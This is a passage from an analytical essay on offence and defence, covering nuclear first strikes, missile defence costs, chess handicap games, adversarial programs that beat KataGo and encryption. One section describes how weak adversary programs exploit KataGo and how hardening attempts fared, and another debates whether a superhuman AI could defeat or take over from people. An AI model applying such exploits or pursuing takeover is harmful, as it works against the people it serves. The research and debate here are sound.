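Correlation can also help the attacker. If the 200 silos always survived or fell together, a 96 per cent chance of destroying each would mean a 96 per cent chance of destroying them all, instead of 0.03 per cent. The defender's weapons may well share such a weakness. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* notes that losing one submarine removes all its missiles at once. A country with silos, submarines and mobile launchers is harder to disarm than one with the same number of identical weapons, because no single discovery exposes them all.

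### Lieber and Press on a strike against Russia

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American first strike on Russia. They concluded that the United States was close to being able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China, because Russia's force had shrunk and decayed since the Cold War, China was modernising slowly, and American weapons had become more accurate.

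The modelled attack used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 Russian targets, between three and four per target. If the weapons failed independently, each would need roughly an 88 per cent chance of destroying its target for the attack to have an even chance of destroying them all. For the attack to have a 99 per cent chance, each weapon would need a chance of about 97 per cent.

Lieber and Press assumed complete surprise. In their scenario, Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few airfields and its mobile missiles were in their garrisons. The United States had prepared its whole force without Russia noticing, and the first warheads landed before Russian leaders could launch anything. Lieber and Press wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. Russia could afford to send some submarines to sea and some launchers into the countryside, so the United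 States did not dominate under the test used here, which assumes that the defender makes its best choices.

Critics focused on the assumption of surprise. Wirtz, in the exchange with Lantis and colleagues, argued that American leaders would have a strong motive to attack only in a crisis, when both sides would put their forces on alert. The analyst Pavel Podvig's *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006) also disputed the facts. He expected about half of Russia's future land-based missiles, perhaps 75, to be mobile. Some evidence suggested that up to a quarter of these, or about 19, would be in the field in normal times. Lieber and Press replied that, according to experts they had interviewed, at times none were in the field, but they conceded that solid evidence was scarce.

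Wirtz also questioned what the United States would gain from a first strike. He cited an older estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities could promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people, so even a small chance of retaliation would deter most leaders. The strike would also use up nearly the whole American strategic arsenal and might leave the country weaker than Britain, France or China.

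Lieber and Press replied that none of the three letter-writers disputed that the strike was technically possible. They doubted that Russia would accept its weakness, and noted that President Vladimir Putin had promised more defence spending in response. His promise supports their claim that Russia was vulnerable, but also suggests the vulnerability might not last.

### Accuracy and sensing

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press made a broader argument about counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons were making hardened silos vulnerable, better sensors were exposing hidden launchers, and arms reductions had left fewer targets to hit.

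*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the article, reports that improved accuracy raised an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. For a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would have needed 74 independent warheads in 1985 but only three in 2017. For 200 silos, the total falls from 14,800 to 600.

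Lieber and Press give no comparable figure for their argument about sensing. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process their data much faster. Lieber and Press still thought that powerful countries could keep their weapons safe, but that poorer ones would struggle to do so.

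Several physicists and engineers replied in 2018. Alvin Saperstein objected that the argument showed no serious threat to missile submarines. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted the point about silos but said that planners had known of it for decades and had put weapons on submarines and trucks partly for that reason. They also said that Lieber and Press had listed sensor improvements that help the side searching for weapons without comparing them with improvements that help the side hiding them.

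Lieber and Press responded that the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. They added that many countries keep their mobile missiles in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons can now destroy. Both points are good reasons not to treat submarines or trucks as permanently safe. But Carr and MacDonald's objection matters more, because the weapons an attacker cannot find limit its success. MacDonald later went further in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), arguing that other scholars had vastly underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track by implicitly assuming that the defender would operate them badly.

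### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think AI will help attackers find hidden weapons, but probably not reliably enough to end deterrence. They made this argument in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites used to look for wakes. Searching an ocean would still be extremely difficult, because seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are very quiet, and a network of sensors would have to extend into waters where the defender could sabotage it. A submarine's crew or its allies can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine.

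Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and they can use pictures of the launchers from military parades to train image-recognition software. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move the real ones when it is cloudy or make its trucks faster. Most of these measures are cheap, and none requires AI as good as the attacker's.

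Destroying the enemy's command system might not prevent retaliation either. Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their captains to fire if the government has been destroyed. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against the real targets, so its leaders, like the Soviet planners Bunn and Tsipis described, could not know whether a single flaw would affect many parts of their plan.

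The technical literature mostly supports this caution, at least for submarines. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that navies can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect missile submarines as to hunt them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick thought these submarines would probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) is less reassuring. It says that new technologies could together allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, but might also help defenders deceive an attacker and communicate after an attack.

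The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) argues for greater concern because AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country that leads in AI could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that tracking mobile launchers matters only if the defender is on alert, since Russia and China keep theirs in garrison during peacetime.

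The outcome depends largely on whether the defender notices the attacker's lead in time to respond. Sending more launchers out of their garrisons costs far less than building a worldwide surveillance network, so a slow and visible lead in AI would probably keep the attacker ahead without letting it win outright. A secret or very sudden lead would be more dangerous. Lalwani accepted that a "fast takeoff", in which AI abilities grow too quickly for rivals to respond, could change the outcome. Fear of such a breakthrough could itself create risks, such as threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

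### Missile defence reverses the roles

A country that expects some enemy missiles to survive its first strike might hope to shoot them down. Because the enemy needs to get only one warhead through, the country that struck first must again succeed everywhere, this time by stopping every warhead.

Pimpale puts the number of US interceptors against intercontinental missiles at 44, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If one interceptor's miss doesn't affect another's chance of hitting, four interceptors have a 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 per cent, chance of stopping a single warhead. Against 11 warheads, with four interceptors for each, the chance of stopping them all is only 63 per cent. If one submarine fired 200 warheads, 156 of them would face no interceptor, even if the United States used only one interceptor per warhead.

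A first strike and a missile defence can strengthen each other. If a strike on 200 silos left eight missiles, each with one warhead and no decoys, the 44 interceptors would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all eight. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence essential to a disarming strike, and he suggests AI might make thousands of ground-based and 100,000 space-based interceptors affordable. But if each missile carried three warheads, the chance of stopping all 24 would fall to about one in a thousand.

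Decoys are cheaper still, and in space a light one can mimic a warhead's heat and radar signature. The defender has to fire at anything it cannot rule out, so at four interceptors per object, one warhead with ten convincing decoys would use up all 44 interceptors. AI may get better at telling decoys from warheads, but Winter-Levy points out that the training data would come largely from enemy missile tests, which the enemy can stage to mislead. He adds that even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by ship or underwater drone.

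### Nitze's cost test

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, proposed a test for the missile defences that Reagan wanted to build. They had to survive an attack and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding enough defence to stop one more missile must cost less than adding the missile. Otherwise the enemy could cancel every improvement for less money, and would have good reason to keep building missiles.

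If stopping a warhead takes four interceptors, the defender spends less than the attacker only if each interceptor costs less than a quarter of what the attacker pays to deliver the warhead. If the attacker adds ten decoys that the defender cannot identify, the defender needs 44 interceptors, and each must cost less than one forty-fourth of the price of the warhead and decoys together. Winter-Levy mentions that Americans have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's.

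The same test applies to attack drones, which CSIS's *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield* describes as fundamentally missiles. US Army budget documents from the mid-2020s price a Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor at about $4 million. Most published estimates for an Iranian-designed Shahed drone are between $20,000 and $50,000. If each drone costs $35,000, a defender that fires one interceptor at each drone spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker.

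Firing the Patriot can still make sense if the drone is heading for a power station worth far more than $4 million, and a rich defender may be able to keep doing this against a poor attacker. But the defence still fails Nitze's test, because each additional drone costs much less than the interceptor needed to stop it.

Cheaper interceptors can reverse the result. In 2025 Ukraine began using large numbers of small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $5,000 and hits half the time, the defender spends $10,000 on average to destroy a $35,000 Shahed drone, and so passes the test. Nobody has a similarly cheap way to stop a nuclear warhead in space.

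### Why more spending may not help the defender

In the ground invasion that Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled, growth on both sides eventually favoured the defender. They doubt that missile defence works this way. Their example is a warship that fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, dividing them evenly. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

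E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is one half, Q is 1 and the ship fires two interceptors at every missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits. If both sides grow tenfold, 100 missiles produce 25 hits, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. If only the defender grows, and fires ten interceptors at each of 10 missiles, the average falls to about 0.01 hits. But a ship with only 20 interceptors can engage at most 20 missiles, and the rest arrive unopposed.

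The trend would turn in the defender's favour only if the ship had enough interceptors in the air to block every path to it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is unlikely even with an almost unlimited supply, because the interceptors would obstruct and destroy one another. A real ship can also store and launch only a limited number.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about using drones to defend against drone swarms. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn, so they might eventually fill the airspace that the attacker has to cross. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and expect larger swarms to help the attacker first.

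## Board games between unequal players

Chess and Go are good ways to measure how much a player can achieve through skill alone. Both players normally start with equal forces, see the whole board and move in turn, so the outcome depends almost entirely on skill. By contrast, an attacker can overwhelm a missile defence with numbers alone.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

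E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.76, a 400-point lead 0.91 and an 800-point lead 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws, so it is not the same as the chance of winning. The formula for expected score has the same form as p = r^m / (1 + r^m), except that a rating gap already combines the size of a lead (r) with how decisive it is (m).

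Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, while the best programs are rated above 3600. The rating formula predicts that a program with a lead of about 720 points would score an average of 0.98 points per game. That figure is unreliable because the best programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another. A rating summarises results against certain opponents at certain speeds, and it can be off by hundreds of points when either changes.

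### Skill ceilings

Under Elo's formula, the stronger player's expected score keeps approaching 1 as the gap grows, but in some games a weaker player can force a draw against any opponent. A careful child can do this in noughts and crosses. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is also a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A checkers player who makes no mistakes therefore can't lose, and even an opponent with unlimited skill would only draw against their program.

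Nobody has solved chess, but games between the best programs suggest a similar limit on what a stronger player can gain. In results DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program. Organisers of computer tournaments now usually start games from unbalanced positions, because the best programs nearly always draw from the normal starting position. Perfect play therefore probably leads to a draw, and a perfect player might gain little against today's best programs. The evidence isn't conclusive, since similar programs may overlook the same winning ideas.

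A ceiling on skill helps the weaker player only if that player is close to it. An ordinary checkers player still makes mistakes and so loses to Schaeffer's program. In chess, the best programs have been so far ahead of people for 20 years that games played on equal terms no longer show how large the gap is.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicap games give a better measure. In a game at "knight odds", the stronger player starts without one knight. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built around a neural network, has versions that play handicap games against anyone on the website Lichess.

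In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the first knight-odds version of Leela Chess Zero by six wins to two, with two draws. The developers then retrained the network on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). That December the new version beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, by six wins to one, with seven draws (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). The program's score rose from 30 to 68 per cent, though the two matches used different mixes of time limits.

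A player who is ahead in material usually wants to swap pieces until the extra one decides the game. The odds versions of the program avoid swaps and keep the position complicated. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler notes that playing the objectively best moves matters much less than maintaining tension, and that the program often has to give up more pawns to do so.

Most of the later results come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds versions. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), he reported Joel Benjamin's hour-long games and a much faster set by Fabiano Caruana, then the world number two. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) writes that Hikaru Nakamura planned to play three games, then decided to continue until he had won a second game. He stopped after 16 games without a second win.

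Two organised events tested larger handicaps. In one, strong club players and masters played the program in person for prize money, mostly at rook odds (Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). In the other, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match in which the program started each game without its queen and the human started without a knight (Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won.

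| Handicap | Time per player | Opponent | Program's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | World top 50, 80 games | 96% | Kaufman |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Caruana, 9 games | 94% | Blass |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura, 16 games | 88% | Kaufman |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 18 games | 83% | Marcogio9 |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | Benjamin (rated 2473), 8 games | 44% | Blass |
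| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | World top 50 (average 2714), 59 games | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | Jerusalem players (average 2166), 31 games | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Xiong (above 2700 in blitz), 34 games | 41% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | 1 min | Players above 3000 on Lichess's one-minute scale, 446 games | 81% | Blass |

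After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated that in long games a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If the program is rated about 3600 without a handicap, giving up a knight offsets about 1,000 rating points and giving up a rook about 1,200. Both figures are rough, because the 3600 rating comes from games between programs and the odds version used only a second or two per move.

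Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives a different exchange rate, about 70 rating points for each point of material, with a knight worth 3 points and a queen 9. That rate may be adequate for comparing one handicap with another, but it can't apply to the step from no handicap to knight odds, since it would make the first knight worth only 210 rating points. The first piece is probably worth so much more because giving it up turns a drawn position into a lost one.

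### Why a short clock favours the program

At rook odds, the program scored 75 per cent in fast games against opponents who averaged 2714. That score corresponds to a lead of 195 rating points, so the program performed like a player rated 2909. In the long games it performed like a player rated 2321. The program moved at about the same speed in both, so the gap of nearly 600 points comes mostly from the humans playing better in the long games.

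People need the extra time because beating the program takes sustained accuracy. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. In the queen-for-knight games, human wins took more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 2 per cent chance of a serious mistake on each move, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 24 per cent. If more thinking time halves the risk per move, the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

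In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that fast games prove little, because people overlook simple things at that speed. Kaufman replied that long games with smaller handicaps would be more interesting, but that titled players are harder to recruit for them with small prizes and cheating is harder to detect. He thought fast games could still show roughly how the program would do in long ones, if several hundred points were subtracted from its rating. Whittington's objection is fair if the games are meant to measure the program's chess skill, but an attacker that can force its opponent to decide quickly also benefits from the mistakes that haste causes.

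At knight odds, the program comes close to dominating the world's best players in fast games, but it only outpaces them overall, because a longer clock makes the games even. When the program gives no odds, a longer clock isn't enough to make the games even.

Players who need only a draw have an easier task still. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost a fast match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. In the same thread, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 reported drawing five of his 14 games at the same odds and speed. In one, he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth between two squares for about a hundred moves, and the program never broke through. He lost the other nine games, so this simple defence was unreliable.

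### The weak program that beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The new program, called an adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's neural network, although it had no access to the network's internal values. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

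The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing when ending the game left the adversary ahead on points. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the repaired version. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

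This adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time, yet it loses to human amateurs. Elo's formula cannot describe this. If KataGo beats a certain amateur 99 per cent of the time, the formula puts the adversary's expected score against that amateur above 0.999, when in fact the adversary usually loses. Capability is therefore not a single scale, and a player who does better against almost everyone can still lose almost every game to one particular opponent.

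Once someone has found the trick, a person can use it without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would beat practically anyone. But finding the trick took a great deal of practice against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. An attacker without such a copy would have a much harder job. The adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other superhuman Go programs that it had never practised on.

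### Attempts to harden KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games started from positions with the dangerous rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 65 per cent of games against the KataGo of December 2023 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 27 per cent when it examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI. A later adversary won 56 per cent at 65,536 positions against the stronger KataGo of May 2024. The researchers also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

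For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the newest attacker won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

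The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The resulting program played at the level of top human players but lost 78 per cent of its games to a version of the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the offence–defence balance seems to favour attackers, although finding new attacks in their nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. The attackers came out ahead partly because they always trained last, against a program that could no longer learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defenders that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Until somebody does, the experiments show that attackers can easily stay ahead of a hardened KataGo, but not that they could dominate one that kept learning.

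### Moves nobody can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, uses chess to argue that a superior mind would win by moves its opponents cannot foresee. An amateur can predict that a grandmaster will beat them but not which moves the grandmaster will make, because anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play as well as the grandmaster. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky compared people fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing the chess engine Stockfish. If he is right, the fact that people can't imagine how an AI would win is not evidence that it would lose.

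The odds games support part of this. Caruana knew he was a knight ahead and should swap pieces, but he still scored only half a point in nine games. But predicting that the stronger player will win works only when the game leaves enough room for skill. Noughts and crosses leaves too little, so the safe prediction there is a draw.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra skill helps less and less in chaotic real-world settings as the time horizon grows. They also expected people to have AI tools that are good at short-term tasks, which would shrink the advantage of an AI pursuing long-term plans of its own.

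Suppose chaos doubles small errors in a forecast every day. A forecaster who measures today's conditions a thousand times more precisely can forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A millionfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about 20 days.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts made a similar point about pinball in 2023. Tiny errors in the ball's position grow with every bounce, so nobody could predict more than about a dozen bounces, however intelligent they were. Good players don't need to, because they can catch the ball on a flipper, which stops the errors from growing, and aim again. An AI that can observe and correct its course would similarly need much less foresight than one that has to commit to a plan in advance.

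Another answer, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that nobody can predict the path of each molecule in an ice cube dropped into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. This shows that an unpredictable process can have a predictable result, but not that a contest with a smarter opponent is such a process, which is the point in dispute. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that many real tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance as chess does, and gave election forecasting as an example of one that does not.

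Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between complexity and chance. A complicated chess position has a definite answer that the stronger player is more likely to find, which is why the odds versions of Leela play for complicated positions. Skill gives no such advantage when the outcome is random. If a coin toss decided half of all games and skill the other half, a perfect player would win only 75 per cent of the time. Barak and Edelman's reply is therefore most convincing against a plan that must run for years without correction, and much less so against an attack that is over in an afternoon, like Pizarro's ambush.

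## Encryption against attackers with far more computing power

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Cryptographers choose the key at random, as if by tossing a fair coin, so skill doesn't help an attacker predict it. The defenders are two people exchanging messages, and the attacker is an eavesdropper who sees everything they send. With a good cipher, one phone can keep a message secret from an attacker who owns every computer on Earth. The message's safety depends on how fast the attacker's work grows as the defenders do more work.

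### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender adds each key bit to the matching message bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the receiver adds the key again to recover the message. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the eavesdropper sees 1101.

The eavesdropper can try all 16 possible keys, but this only produces all 16 possible messages, with no sign of which is right. With longer texts, a ciphertext that decrypts to ATTACK under one key decrypts to DEFEND under another that is equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof of this property in 1949. In his terms, a cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and ciphertext c:

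P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

The ciphertext contains no information about the message except its length, so even unlimited computing power does not help an eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who thought an attack was 70 per cent likely before intercepting the message should still think it 70 per cent likely afterwards. The defender therefore wins outright against any eavesdropper, but only on secrecy, because someone who can alter the ciphertext can flip a chosen bit of the message without knowing what it says.

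Shannon also proved that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. To send a gigabyte, the two sides must first share a gigabyte of key by another secure route. They can use that key only once. If they use it for two messages, a codebreaker can add the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the sum of the messages, and can often separate them. The Soviet Union reused some of its keys in the 1940s, and American and British codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

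Couriers could carry key tapes for the Cold War teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. An online shop can't send a courier to every new customer, so almost all modern encryption uses short keys and gives up perfect secrecy.

### Forty bits against a trillion

A cipher with a short key, typically 128 or 256 bits, can scramble messages of any length. An eavesdropper can now try every key until one produces readable text. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so if the cipher has no weakness that allows a shortcut, an attacker who can test A keys succeeds with probability:

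E[S] = min(1, A / 2^k)

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to search. Adding 40 bits multiplies that number by about 1.1 trillion, which is enough to offset a trillionfold increase in the attacker's speed.

DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, had a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and could have tried them all in about nine days. A machine a trillion times faster would still take about 120 million years to try every 128-bit key.

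This protection takes very little computation for the defender. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, encrypts data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40 per cent more work from the defender and multiplies the number of keys an attacker must search by more than 10³⁸. Just counting from zero to 2²⁵⁶ on a conventional computer would use the Sun's whole output for more than 10²⁰ years, even at the lowest energy per step physically possible at the temperature of deep space.

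Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer could search in about the square root of the usual number of steps, so finding a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. Doubling the key length would raise that to about 2¹²⁸. Dividing the search among 10,000 quantum computers would make it only about 100 times faster than using one.

If AES has no large weakness, the defender has an overwhelming advantage over any attacker who relies on exhaustive search. Real attackers usually look for an easier method, such as exploiting a flaw in the software that implements the cipher. The sender and receiver must also agree on a key, which is difficult if they have never met.

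### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, found a way for two strangers, here called Alice and Bob, to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to their whole conversation.

1. Alice writes n puzzles. Each hides a random serial number and a random key, and takes about n steps to solve.
2. Alice sends Bob all the puzzles. He picks one at random, solves it and openly sends back its serial number.
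3. Alice looks up that serial number in her own list, and both of them use the key that goes with it.

Alice and Bob each do about n steps. The eavesdropper also sees the serial number, but can't tell which puzzle contains it without solving them. On average, the eavesdropper has to solve half of the puzzles, which takes n²/2 steps.

Suppose n is 1,000,000 and Bob's computer performs a million steps a second. Bob needs one second, and an eavesdropper with the same computer needs nearly six days. An eavesdropper with a computer a million times faster needs only half a second, so Alice and Bob lose their advantage. They can raise n to a billion so that the faster eavesdropper again needs nearly six days. But each of them must then work for about 17 minutes to agree on one key, and if each puzzle is 100 bytes, Alice must send 100 gigabytes.

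| Scheme | Attacker's cost | What the defender must add if the attacker becomes a trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | No amount of computing is enough | Nothing |
| Secret key of k bits, no shortcut | About 2^k | 40 bits |
| Merkle's puzzles | About n² | A million times as much work |

A better puzzle design would not help much. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that if Alice and Bob take n steps and rely only on an idealised scrambling function, an eavesdropper never needs more than about n² steps. A quantum eavesdropper using Grover's search would need only about n steps to break Merkle's original scheme, which leaves Alice and Bob no advantage. To get a bigger gap, they need a problem with more mathematical structure, which an attacker may find a way to exploit.

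### Shor's algorithm against RSA

In RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, the recipient multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, N. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but decrypting it is believed to require the primes. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, though RSA's security only "probably" depends on factoring being hard.

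The best published method of factoring on ordinary computers is much faster than trying every divisor, so RSA needs longer keys than AES. By the usual estimates, a 1,024-bit RSA key is about as strong as an 80-bit secret key, and a 3,072-bit RSA key about as strong as a 128-bit one. This tripling in length makes decryption roughly 27 times slower for Bob and the attack about 280 trillion times slower.

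In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that removes this advantage. It uses the repeating cycle of remainders left when the powers of a number are divided by N. If N is 15, the powers of 7 leave remainders 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the prime factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15.

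For a real RSA key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a huge number of powers at once in a superposition, then apply a Fourier transform, which makes the wrong cycle lengths largely cancel out. Some starting numbers don't yield the factors, but a few attempts are normally enough.

The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the RSA key length, and so does the work of decrypting a message with the key. Doubling the key length therefore slows both sides about eightfold. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer would dominate any defender who stayed with RSA. The same applies to elliptic-curve cryptography, a more efficient alternative that secures much of the internet, because a version of Shor's algorithm breaks it too. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a large enough quantum computer. In 2025 Craig Gidney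 of Google estimated that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week.

### An hour on one processor core

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. NIST, the US standards agency, began an open competition for such schemes in 2016. One candidate, SIKE, hid its secret in a chain of maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to another round of study.

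Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Its designers had meant that version to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit secret key, but the attack took about 10 trillion clock cycles, or 2⁴³. SIKE's users had to publish how their secret maps moved certain points, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the maps from this.

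Even the largest version was broken in less than a day, so longer keys did not solve the problem. Researchers had studied the underlying scheme for 11 years without finding the flaw, although the mathematics needed to find it had been in print for 25 years. A long record of failed attacks is therefore evidence only that a scheme resists the methods attackers have tried.

SIKE was not yet a standard, and defenders could switch to other schemes, so the attack defeated SIKE without defeating encryption in general.

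### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

Cryptographers would like a proof that no such shortcut exists, but for any practical public-key scheme, such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Interactive proofs take this difference between solving and checking much further.

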